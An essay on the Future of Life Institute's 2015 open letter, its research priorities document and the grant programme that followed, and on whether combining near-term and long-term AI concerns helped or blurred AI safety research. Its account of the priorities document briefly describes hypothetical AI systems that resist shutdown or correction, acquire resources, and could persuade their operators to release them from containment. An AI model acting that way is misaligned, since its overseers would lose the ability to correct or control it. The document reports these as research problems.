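# Combining near-term and long-term AI concerns in one agenda: the 2015 beneficial AI programme and its consequences

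## What did the 2015 agenda join together?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make artificial intelligence (AI) "robust and beneficial". An accompanying research priorities document put job losses, liability for self-driving cars, privacy and software bugs in the same programme as the control of machines more intelligent than people. These two texts make up the 2015 agenda. Thousands of people signed the letter, including many of the best-known researchers in AI. People still disagree about whether the combination won wider support for research on AI risk or blurred the purpose of that research.

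Near-term concerns are problems with AI systems that exist or soon will, such as job loss, liability, privacy, bias and software failure. Long-term concerns are problems people expect from AI that matches or exceeds humans in most cognitive tasks, above all the loss of human control over it. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every cognitive task. A joint agenda is a programme that asks for support for work on both kinds of concern together.

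Two research communities now work on these problems. The AI safety community tries to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliable and under control. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the institute's longer companion to the priorities document, describes a fairly modest technical aim for this work. Nobody can predict exactly what complex software will do, so researchers try to show that its behaviour will stay within certain bounds. The AI ethics community is concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms of systems already in use. The line between the communities doesn't quite match the line between near and long term, since a self-driving car that misreads the road is both a near-term problem and a safety problem. Field-building means deliberately working to create a research field through people, money, venues, shared problems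 and scientific standing. The 2015 agenda was field-building in this sense, and a grant programme followed within the year.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute began in May 2014 with a launch event at MIT, according to its *Our history*. Its founders were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the statistics student Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who ran it at first. Its stated mission is now to steer transformative technologies away from "extreme, large-scale risks" and towards benefiting life.

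The agenda came out of the Future of Life Institute's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers kept the press out and adopted Chatham House rules, under which nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission. Most of the public record is the programme and some speakers' slides, in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). These are good evidence of what the organisers wanted people to discuss, but much weaker evidence of what anyone concluded.

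The first morning had four overview talks, one for each theme. Ryan Calo, a law professor, spoke on AI and the law, and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, spoke on AI and the economy. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, discussed how and when people might create human-level AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, covered the long-term future of intelligence.

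Each theme then had a three-hour session. The economics session covered how to gain from AI while limiting unwanted effects on the labour market. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, was among the speakers at the session on human-level AI. A third session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which do the same in turn, until they far exceed human ability. The speakers at this session were Tallinn, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, and Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla. The last session was on law and ethics, and its panel included Calo, Google's general counsel, and the president of the main scientific society for AI.

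Present-day and speculative topics each had two sessions and equal time. The word "ethics" appeared in both, covering what a superhuman machine should value as well as who should pay when a car hits someone. The organisers told participants in the human-level AI session to leave questions about ethics and machines' goals for the intelligence explosion session that afternoon. The next morning, "ethics" appeared alongside lawsuits over car crashes, criminal uses of AI, and rules for military and financial systems.

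### The letter

The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. The first two describe progress in the field and the money that even small improvements in performance now bring. In the third, the signatories call for more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial, which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They refer the reader to the priorities document for details.

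The letter's four paragraphs do not mention superintelligence, human extinction or the loss of human control. They refer to "potential pitfalls" without naming any, and the nearest thing to a long-term concern is a passing reference to an earlier panel with "Long-Term AI Futures" in its title. Researchers who worried only about buggy software in cars and researchers who worried about human extinction could therefore both sign without reservation.

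The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when it appeared in the Winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*, and the total on the institute's page is now 11,251. The signatories include the deep learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the founders of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking, Musk, economists, philosophers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that worked only on superintelligence.

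### The priorities document

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, an Oxford researcher on machine superintelligence, drafted the priorities document with comments from people at the conference. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) has nearly the same title as the letter and divides the work into "short-term" and "long-term" priorities.

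| Heading | Short-term part | Long-term part |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impact | Forecasts of which jobs machines will take and when; disruption of finance, insurance and other markets; policies such as retraining and basic income; better measures than GDP | No counterpart |
| Law and ethics | Liability for autonomous vehicles; trade-offs between injury and damage; autonomous weapons; privacy; the duties of computer scientists | No counterpart |
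| Verification | Proofs that safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, meet formal constraints | Proofs about systems that modify or improve themselves |
| Validity | Systems that meet their formal requirements and still behave badly | How learned human concepts carry over to new situations; how machines could learn human values |
| Security | Defence against hackers and malware, including attacks that use AI | "Containers" for AI systems that might cause harm outside them |
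| Control | Handing over between automated driving and a human driver | Systems that do not resist shutdown or correction; limits on the gathering of resources |

The long-term part leaves out economics and law. The four computer science headings connect it to the near-term part.

Verification means trying to prove that a system has certain formal properties, or in the document's shorthand, "Did I build the system right?" The proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Programmers had already verified some ordinary software this way, including seL4, the core of an operating system. AI is harder to verify because a robot acts in a world that its designer only partly understands. The long-term part adds the problem of a system that rewrites itself, which would need some assurance that its successor is reliable. Proving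 this is the obvious approach, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful enough formal system cannot straightforwardly prove the reliability of a similar system without becoming inconsistent.

Validity ("Did I build the right system?") concerns systems that pass the proof and still do something nobody wanted. This can happen because φ is false in the real world, or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second case with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell's textbook. The robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so it dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, over and over. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

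They expect that writing out human preferences in full may not be practical for very capable systems acting across many domains. Even turning a body of law into a mathematical goal is far beyond what anyone can do, and a literal version would work badly because legislators assume that people will apply laws with common sense. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants by observing their behavior. Researchers now call the general problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend "alignment".

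Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties. In the short-term part of the agenda, the attackers are outsiders, either criminals or states. In the long-term part, the AI system itself may be the attacker, and the question is whether engineers could contain it, perhaps by designing the system and its container together.

Control is the ability of people to intervene once a system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). The short-term example is a car that returns control of the steering to its driver. The long-term argument is that a system that selects whatever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid being switched off, because that would leave the task unfinished. It will tend to avoid being altered or put to another use for the same reason. Systems without this tendency are "corrigible", and the three authors thought research on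 building them looked tractable. By similar reasoning, a system will tend to acquire resources, because they are useful for almost any task.

Superintelligence appears by name only at the very end of the control section. The paragraph contains little argument and consists mostly of two quotations, from a 2009 panel report and a 2014 Stanford memo. The document's tone also shifted a little between drafts. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark close their draft of 23 January 2015 with the hope that AI will be "aligned with human interests", but they close the printed article by protesting that critics had called the agenda "anti-AI".

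### The earlier AAAI panel

The letter and the priorities document both cite the panel as a precedent. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened it in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Selman. Its members worked in three groups and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. One group, "pace, concerns, control", studied the long-term outcomes of AI. Another studied shorter-term challenges such as privacy and malicious software, and the third studied ethical and legal issues such as liability. The panel had therefore brought together the main parts of the 2015 agenda six years earlier, though not the labour market.

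The emphasis, though, was nearly the reverse. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the experts were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, of a "coming singularity", and of "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The priorities document quotes this passage but replaces the last two items with an ellipsis. The quotation keeps the scepticism about an intelligence explosion and the panel's wish for more research, so it isn't exactly a distortion, but it leaves out the panel's doubts about loss of control, the central long-term concern of the 2015 agenda. It also leaves out that the long-term group wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

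Some of the panel's members had probably changed their views by 2015. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, and at least eight of them signed the letter, including both chairs. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for the Puerto Rico session, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside the field and struck researchers as too alarmist. Five years later he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. The signatures are weak evidence of such a change because the letter was so general. Selman's account is better evidence, though it is one person's impression.

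### The missing topics

The short-term part has no entry on algorithmic discrimination, in which AI systems treat people worse because of their race, sex or other group membership, for instance in lending or hiring. Race, class and gender appear once, under labour market forecasting, where Russell and colleagues remark that the income gaps caused by automation may fall along those lines. That remark covers people losing jobs to automation but not AI systems deciding whom to hire. Fairness is central to AI ethics, so this is a large gap in a programme meant to cover present-day problems.

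Discrimination by AI systems was also missing from a Stanford memo that predates the 2015 agenda, Horvitz (2014), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The memo lists eighteen topics for a century-long programme of studies on AI and society, from privacy and warfare to the philosophy of mind. One topic is democracy, under which Horvitz worried about systems that learn to sway voters covertly. The priorities document quotes the memo on superintelligence but has no entry on political persuasion.

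Russell, Dewey and Tegmark warned that their examples were not an exhaustive list, and a short article has to leave things out. The institute's longer survey had far more room, so it is a fair test of whether lack of space explains the omissions. It has seven pages on the short term, twelve on the long term, and five on forecasting and policy. It also discusses the long term much more frankly than the other two texts. It calls superintelligence "a very real possibility" and devotes pages to confining such a system, including screening the human operators it might persuade to release it.

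*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* adds nothing on discrimination. It repeats the sentence about race, class and gender word for word, still in the section on jobs. The word "fairness" appears once, alongside compassion, generosity and mercy, in a passage on how to give ethics to machines with human-level or greater intelligence. The writers did invite potential grantees to propose relevant topics that the writers had not thought of.

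## Why put present-day and long-term concerns in one agenda?

### The organisers' stated aim

The organisers wanted mainstream AI researchers to treat AI safety as a respectable subject. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a March 2014 meeting at his house where about thirty students, professors and other thinkers broadly agreed that their first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. The Puerto Rico conference served that goal. Tegmark writes that he and his colleagues wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", so that researchers would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start right away.

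In his telling, a handful of independent thinkers who were not professional AI researchers had done most of the earlier work on long-term risk. Mainstream researchers often dismissed it as Luddite scaremongering. Some AI researchers he knew did worry, but many of them kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist.

The organisers therefore tried hard not to sound alarmed, and gave the conference the least alarming title they could think of. They kept journalists out, partly because of how the press had covered a talk Musk gave at MIT in autumn 2014. Musk spoke for an hour about space, then used the phrase "summoning the demon" in answer to one question about AI, and most of the press reported only that phrase. Tegmark wanted to build consensus by stressing common ground, and he thought division was more profitable for the press.

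Musk, who became the programme's main funder, at first doubted that it would work. He told Tegmark so by phone on 27 December 2014, eight days before he announced his donation. He raised one of the more serious objections to the plan, fearing that a safety research programme would create a false sense of security and that reckless developers would carry on while only claiming to care about safety. Tegmark pointed to the benefits of making the topic mainstream and getting more AI researchers to work on it, and Musk agreed to fund the programme.

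Tegmark wrote this two years later, as an organiser pleased with the result, but there is some evidence from the time that he didn't invent the aim in hindsight. In an April 2015 post, the Future of Life Institute (2015) welcomed how quickly the public had moved from asking whether the concerns were legitimate to asking how to handle them.

But making AI safety mainstream is a different aim from joining it to near-term topics. Tegmark's account of the conference doesn't describe a plan to use jobs and self-driving cars to make superintelligence easier to accept. The closest he comes is a remark about the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar, where participants endorsed principles that mention superintelligence and existential risk by name. He says they could never have adopted those principles in Puerto Rico, where "pitfalls" was the scariest word to make it into the letter. This suggests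 that the organisers knew how much their audience would accept in 2015, but it doesn't show that they included the near-term topics to win acceptance for the long-term ones.

The organisers may simply have thought that both sets of problems mattered. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for the general public, gives a separate reason for each. Near-term work matters because a crash that is only a nuisance on a laptop is a disaster in a pacemaker or a power grid. Long-term work matters because a system better than people at every cognitive task might pursue goals that conflict with theirs. The two motives are compatible, and the organisers probably had both.

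### The home-insurance argument

In 2015, people readily accepted that self-driving cars raised legal questions. The long-term topics needed more defence, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave at the start of the long-term section of the priorities document.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" says that some AI researchers want to build systems that surpass people in most cognitive tasks, and that success would have a major impact on society. Estimates of the probability of success vary widely, but few people would say with great confidence that it is negligible, because confident dismissals have a poor record. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before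 Sputnik. The probability only has to be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in research, just as a modest chance of fire justifies home insurance.

Tegmark adds that some of the safety problems may take decades to solve, so researchers should start well before anyone knows when the technology will arrive. AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference disagreed widely about when that would be. In a poll there, their median guess for human-level AI was 2055 according to Tegmark's book, or 2045 according to the Future of Life Institute's introduction, and some guessed it would take hundreds of years. Even someone who guessed 2150 could accept the insurance argument.

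It is a good argument for spending something on long-term safety, but not for the larger claims that people use it to support.

The priorities document refers to the probability that researchers will succeed in building very capable AI, whereas the relevant probability for home insurance is that of a fire. To complete the analogy, a reader has to add the probability that such an AI would do serious harm, which the stories about Rutherford don't help estimate. Tegmark's book has a slightly different version, in which the *risks* need only be non-negligible. That version fits the analogy better, but it assumes the point that sceptics were most likely to dispute.

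There is also a difference between insurance and prevention. An insurance policy pays out after the fire. Safety research is more like a sprinkler system, which is worth buying only if it works. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, turned this into a calculation. Jones, a Stanford economist, imagines a person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

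s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the probability of extinction and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of the spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V. (V is about 180 because American regulators value a life at about $10 million and average consumption is about $56,000 a year.) Multiplying the three values gives 0.018, so it could make sense to spend about 1.8% of national income on the problem each year. His fuller model gives a baseline of 15.8%, without counting any benefit to future generations.

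These are enormous sums, and they cut against the word "modest". Anyone who accepted a 1% risk and thought that research could halve it should have wanted far more than the 2015 agenda asked for. At the other end, Jones finds that spending isn't worthwhile at all when the risk is low and the available methods are ineffective. If the risk shrinks while his other baseline values stay the same, his equation gives zero spending at a risk of about a quarter of one percent. Most people wouldn't call a one in 400 chance of human extinction negligible. I would not lean on the exact threshold, though,

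 because it depends on how Jones models the effect of spending, and the first few million dollars in a neglected field may do more good than his curve assumes.

Above all, the insurance argument compares long-term research only with doing nothing, so it doesn't help a funder rank that research against work on privacy or safer cars. A homeowner with a leaking roof may agree that fire insurance is sensible and still pay the roofer first. Tegmark's own example is Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, who had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark says that Ng does care about AI safety but gives priority to short-term problems because he expects advanced AI to take longer. Ng could therefore accept the whole insurance argument without changing his own work.

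### How a joint agenda could widen support or blur priorities

For an AI researcher in 2014, the main danger in signing a statement about AI risk was damage to their reputation. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) quotes the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's explanation that his colleagues avoided work on advanced future AI because they might "risk losing our respectability". Signing a statement as general as the 2015 letter is much less risky, because nobody can tell from the signature whether the signer believes in superintelligence.

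Well-known signers then make it easier for others to join. Before the conference, Tegmark phoned many AI researchers to recruit enough of them to attract the rest. He noticed that after the letter came out, it became harder to claim that people who worried about AI didn't understand it, because those people now included many of the field's leaders. The letter had this effect whether or not those leaders had signed because of the long-term concerns.

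Near-term topics also give people work they can start right away. According to Baum, AI researchers mostly choose near-term work because they see more intellectual merit in it, and they find long-term AI speculative and untestable. A list of problems they can work on with familiar methods avoids this objection. After the institute's grant winners presented their highly mathematical work in 2017, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi joked that the field's boring meetings showed it had arrived.

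A statement that almost anyone can sign also rules out very little. Most AI researchers think their work is beneficial, so a funder can turn down few competent proposals for failing to be "beneficial". Once funding is available, researchers have a reason to relabel work they would have done anyway in the new programme's terms. This needn't be dishonest, since someone who studies errors in image recognition may sincerely believe that the results will help to control superintelligence, and may be right.

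Easier topics can crowd out harder ones without any relabelling. Near-term problems already have data, established methods, journals and expert reviewers, so near-term proposals will tend to look stronger than long-term ones. Near-term work also produces results sooner, which attracts students. The field could grow quickly while the number of people working on superintelligence barely changed. That would be close to what Musk feared, since outsiders would see a thriving field and assume that somebody was dealing with the problem.

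### An invented example

Suppose a funder has 37 grants to give and cares only about research on controlling superintelligence. It can invite proposals for that research alone, or for anything that makes AI robust and beneficial. The numbers below are invented, although the 300 proposals and 37 grants are close to the figures Tegmark gives for the real 2015 programme.

| | Narrow call | Broad call |
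|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 40 | 300 |
| Share on target | 75% | 20% |
| Proposals on target | 30 | 60 |
| On-target grants if reviewers can always tell | 30 | 37 |
| On-target grants if reviewers cannot tell at all | about 28 | about 7 |

With perfect reviewers, the broad call does better. All 37 grants go to on-target work, and the reviewers can pick the best of 60 on-target proposals. The narrow call yields only 30 on-target proposals, so the last seven grants go to other work or are not awarded. If the reviewers choose at random, the broad call does much worse, funding about 7 on-target proposals compared with 28 under the narrow call.

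The narrow call hardly depends on the reviewers, who reject only three of 40 proposals. The broad call depends on them almost completely, because reaching 28 on-target grants would require them to fund on-target proposals at about twelve times the rate of the others. That may be easy when the others are openly about insurance markets or privacy law. It is much harder when applicants relabel their proposals as on-target, which a generous programme with vague aims encourages.

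The example leaves out two points in favour of the broad call. Many supporters of the 2015 agenda wanted near-term research for its own sake, so they would count most of the 300 proposals as on target. Some people who arrive through a broad call may also move to long-term problems later, and a funder who expected many to do so could accept a bad first round.

### Later arguments for cooperation

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute think tank, makes the fullest case for expecting such moves. He divides AI experts into "presentists", who want to focus attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus it on AI that could transform the world. He bases this description on his reading and his dealings with both groups, not on a survey.

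Some of the futurists Baum describes just want to build human-level AI. Others start from the ethical view that all lives count equally, which means future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than there are lives today. When these futurists decide what to work on, they compare advanced AI with nuclear war and global warming, and hardly consider near-term AI problems. Baum finds this ironic, because the principle of equality that leads them to pass over racial bias in today's algorithms is also the main reason to oppose it.

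Baum proposes replacing the division between presentists and futurists with one between "societalists", who think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who value it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society would then be allies. As an example, he rewrites a passage by Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who had called the fear of superintelligence a distraction. In his version, the distraction is the celebration of AI as a pure intellectual triumph, and he lists discrimination, unsafe cars and a possible existential threat together as problems for society.

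The allies could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, do technical research that applies to both present-day and future AI, and develop policy. Baum thinks near-term policy work would prepare governments for later problems, because lawyers would learn about AI and AI experts would take government jobs.

In practice, Baum would often put near-term issues first, since AI researchers and politicians already care about them. He expects this to help with long-term issues too. Norms last, so researchers who learn to care about the effects of today's AI should still care when AI is much more powerful. People who start thinking about ethics may also come to think about future generations. This near-term-first strategy is Baum's own proposal and does not appear in Tegmark's account of Puerto Rico.

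There is little evidence for either mechanism. To show that norms can last, Baum cites those against slavery, racism and sexism, but these had the support of mass movements and eventually laws. He also says that many futurists arrived at their views by thinking about future generations. But by his own account they tended to start from ethics and then discover AI, and many were philosophers or cosmologists. Their example is weak evidence about whether a computer scientist who works on fair lending will take up superintelligence. Baum also leaves the division of money to "normal ethical and political debate", so his societalists would still have to argue about it.

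Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, ask for less. In a two-page comment they argue that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. People concerned with the long term should pay attention to the short term, because the research directions, policies and collaborations that take shape now could affect what happens much later. People concerned with the short term could in turn use the other group's forecasting and its planning for contingencies. Neither man was a neutral observer, since ÓhÉigeartaigh had been in Puerto Rico and both attended the 2017 sequel. Their reasons seem sound to me as reasons for the two groups to read each other's work. They are weaker as reasons to share a programme, because

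 each group could learn from the other while raising and spending its own money.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the distinction between near-term and long-term concerns is ambiguous and inconsistent. They would rather ask separately how capable the AI is and how long-lasting, certain and extreme its effects are. Someone might worry that today's surveillance technology could keep a dictatorship in power for centuries, and neither label fits that worry well. On this view, an agenda with a short-term half and a long-term half can hide disagreements within each half.

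Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask what the two groups could do together even if their disagreements persist. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. Such an agreement suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their model is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters never settled where human rights come from.

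They suggest trying it in several areas of AI policy. One is deciding when researchers should publish work that others could misuse. Some people worry about criminals and disinformation, others about the eventual open release of very advanced systems, and both groups could support the same rules for caution. Another is military AI, where the two camps had already worked together for years. A third is limits on covert manipulation, which one person might support to protect consumers and voters now, and another to stop a future regime from permanently fixing its values in place.

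To show that unity pays, Stix and Maas offer three cases from the history of technology:

- **Nanotechnology.** In 2003 a public quarrel between K. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley hardened into a caricature of the whole field. Stix and Maas think the split may have cost researchers the chance to get politicians involved in developing the technology responsibly.
- **Recombinant DNA.** The biologists at the 1975 Asilomar meeting agreed on shared safety standards, and their open discussion of the risks helped to inform policymakers.
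- **Missile defence.** In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists joined forces against anti-ballistic missile systems. They won over key officials and helped bring about the treaty of 1972 that limited such systems.

Three hand-picked cases can't prove much, and these only partly support a joint agenda. The biologists at Asilomar were dealing with one technique and its hazards. The opponents of missile defence, as Stix and Maas themselves stress, still largely agreed on concrete policy goals. Both groups united behind something specific, which supports a narrow programme at least as well as a joint one. Nanotechnology is the closest match, because Baum reports that its researchers also divided over near-term and long-term concerns, but it is also the case where the effect of the division is least certain.

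Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement on policy that skips the reasons is brittle, since nobody knows in advance which new question will break it. They call it a stopgap, and warn that people who agree too early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. They also admit that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent and the underlying debate is hard to settle, both of which some people would dispute. In their worst case, the parties settle on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", and stop discussing their differences without getting any policy.

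By this standard the 2015 open letter looks weak, because "robust and beneficial" is the kind of phrase that Stix and Maas warn about. The priorities document does better because it names particular problems, but it doesn't rank them or divide any money among them. Somebody first had to make those choices when the grant applications came in.

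## Did the joint agenda bring in more people and money?

The Future of Life Institute made those choices in the first half of 2015, when it ran a grant competition based on the priorities document. The competition attracted money, several hundred applicants and some of the best-known people in AI. It is much harder to tell whether the combination of near-term and long-term topics attracted them.

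### The 2015 grant programme

Elon Musk announced a gift of $10 million at the Puerto Rico conference, and the Future of Life Institute issued a call for proposals before the end of January. The call, reproduced in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, ruled out research meant to make AI more capable. It gave priority to keeping AI robust and beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could qualify for priority by working on advanced future AI directly, or on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step towards solving a long-term one. The call was therefore less neutral than the open letter and, on paper, favoured long-term concerns.

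The institute also wanted to fund research that nobody else would. Research that suited its grants would generally be a poor candidate for money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, or from DARPA, the American military's research agency.

Applicants sent a short summary by 1 March, and a review panel invited the better ones to write a full proposal. Nearly 300 researchers and groups applied. They asked for $105 million in all, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), and the programme could pay for about one dollar in every 15 requested. On 1 July the institute named 37 winners, about one applicant in every eight.

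Musk had capped his funding for this round at $6 million, and the institute had to spend $2 million a year for three years, so any project that lasted only one or two years would leave some of the money unspent. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000, which eased this problem and paid for more projects. Howie Lempel, a member of its staff, also helped rework the budgets of about ten grants, partly to fit the three-year schedule.

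The institute announced a total of about $7 million and kept Musk's other $4 million for whichever areas turned out best. It has since given the total as both $7.1 million and $6.5 million. The amounts in its published list add up to $6,704,830.

### Near-term, long-term or both

The list of winners is not divided by time horizon, but *$11M AI safety research program launched*, published by the institute, includes a summary of every project, which we can use to sort them roughly. In the table below, a project is long-term if its summary is about AI at least as capable as people and names no present-day use. It is near-term if the summary mentions only systems that exist or are on the way, or faults in current methods. Projects that combine the two, or concern no particular period, are under "both".

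| Group | Projects | Total | Share of money | Project leaders, with grants in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 18 | $3,038,036 | 45% | Rossi 275, Liang 255, Ermon 250, Dietterich 200, Parkes 200, Platzer 200, Veloso 200, Weld 200, Wellman 200, Wallach 180, Roff 137, Ziebart 134, Li 122, Asaro 117, Aiken 101, Ouyang 100, Rubinstein 99, Vardi 69 |
| Long-term | 13 | $2,930,214 | 44% | Bostrom 1,500, Russell 343, Fallenstein 250, Steunebrink 197, Cotton-Barratt 120, Salamon 112, Baum 100, Herd 98, Christiano 50, Weller 50, Grace 49, Kumar 37, Selman 25 |
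| Both | 6 | $736,580 | 11% | Evans 227, Conitzer 200, Wooldridge 125, Steinhardt 88, Webb 76, Sotala 20 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Paul Christiano's summary never mentions human-level AI, but it deals with tasks too complex for the human overseer to think through unaided, which is a long-term problem. Owain Evans is under "both" because he planned to infer people's preferences from their imperfect choices and to ask whether such a method could capture all human values. Moving one or two projects to another category would change little, unless one of them were Nick Bostrom's.

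Bostrom's $1.5 million grant for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on long-term AI policy made up more than half of the long-term money. Without it, the long-term share falls to 27%, the near-term share rises to 58%, and the average long-term grant is about $119,000, compared with $169,000 for near-term grants.

The near-term projects were mostly about reliability. Thomas Dietterich wanted systems to detect situations their designers hadn't anticipated and request human help. André Platzer had software for proving that machines such as aircraft collision-avoidance systems are safe, and planned to extend it to machines that use AI. Only five of the 18 were mainly about society: legal liability, autonomous weapons, financial markets, the future of work, and a series of workshops on how to govern autonomous machines. Together they received about $700,000. None of the 37 summaries is about algorithmic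 discrimination, which is also missing from the priorities document.

The long-term projects were more varied. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed simple mathematical models of an agent that does not resist correction. Seth Herd planned to test whether an AI with motivations modelled on the brain's would keep them as it learned. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, wanted to use computational complexity theory to estimate how quickly AI might surpass the human level.

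Between 44% and 90% of the money served the programme's declared priority, depending on which projects count. The lower figure includes only the long-term projects. The higher one adds the "both" group and all 13 technical near-term projects, if these are accepted as important first steps. Much of the later disagreement about the 2015 agenda is over whether to count these additional projects, which the grant list can't settle.

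Work outside computer science received a smaller share than the institute had planned. If forecasting counts as policy and conferences count as education, the list gives computer science about 57%, compared with a very rough expectation of 50% in the call. Policy received about 26% (20% expected), law, ethics and economics about 10% (15% expected), and education about 7% (15% expected). This fits a January statement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge that most of Musk's gift would go to technical research (CSER 2015).

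### Who the newcomers were

The most prominent computer scientists joined the programme through its near-term topics. Dietterich was president of AAAI, Manuela Veloso was one of its past presidents, and Francesca Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. All three had near-term grants. Rossi said the programme's emphasis on safe AI and multidisciplinary work filled a gap in international funding.

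The long-term money mostly went to people already concerned with AI risk. Six of the 13 long-term grants, worth nearly three quarters of the money, went to groups in that small community: Bostrom's institute at Oxford, MIRI (which had two), the Center for Applied Rationality, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Seth Baum's think tank. The other seven grants went to researchers and totalled about $800,000. Two of these researchers, Christiano and Ramana Kumar, were working with MIRI by the summer of 2015, and a third, Stuart Russell, had helped to draft the priorities document.

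So the newcomers were mainly on the near-term side, as one would expect if near-term topics made the programme easier to join. The long-term side would gain more if some of them later moved over, and there are signs that they at least met the people who worked on it. In June 2016 MIRI and Bostrom's institute ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops on robust and beneficial AI, attended by more than 50 people from 25 institutions. Dietterich, Rossi and Michael Wellman, who studied trading algorithms, all took part. The same month, Dietterich and Percy Liang organised a workshop on reliable machine learning with two MIRI researchers at one of the field's main conferences. It covered fairly ordinary engineering topics, such as protecting a classifier from an attacker who tampers with its training data.

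The programme's grants paid for little of any one person's time. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her $49,310 grant, with a smaller one from Bostrom's institute, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than a single graduate student costs.

The low budgets were partly deliberate. On the advice of its first-round reviewers, the institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who worried about the budget pressure and had considered withdrawing. It suspected that some strong proposals from leading institutions had been dropped between rounds for this reason. It also thought this might partly explain why few of the winners worked on deep learning, which trains large artificial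 neural networks on data and was behind most of the recent progress in AI. If Open Philanthropy was right, the programme funded more people by keeping grants small but missed some of the researchers it most needed.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons and its later verdict

Open Philanthropy came to AI through its work on global catastrophic risks, so its interest was mainly long-term, but it still wanted a broad programme. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explained that the field was too young for anyone to know which research would matter once AI was advanced enough to be dangerous. Open Philanthropy hoped that experts from different backgrounds would try different approaches. This argument for breadth is better in at least one way than the one about respectability, because it would hold even if nobody needed persuading.

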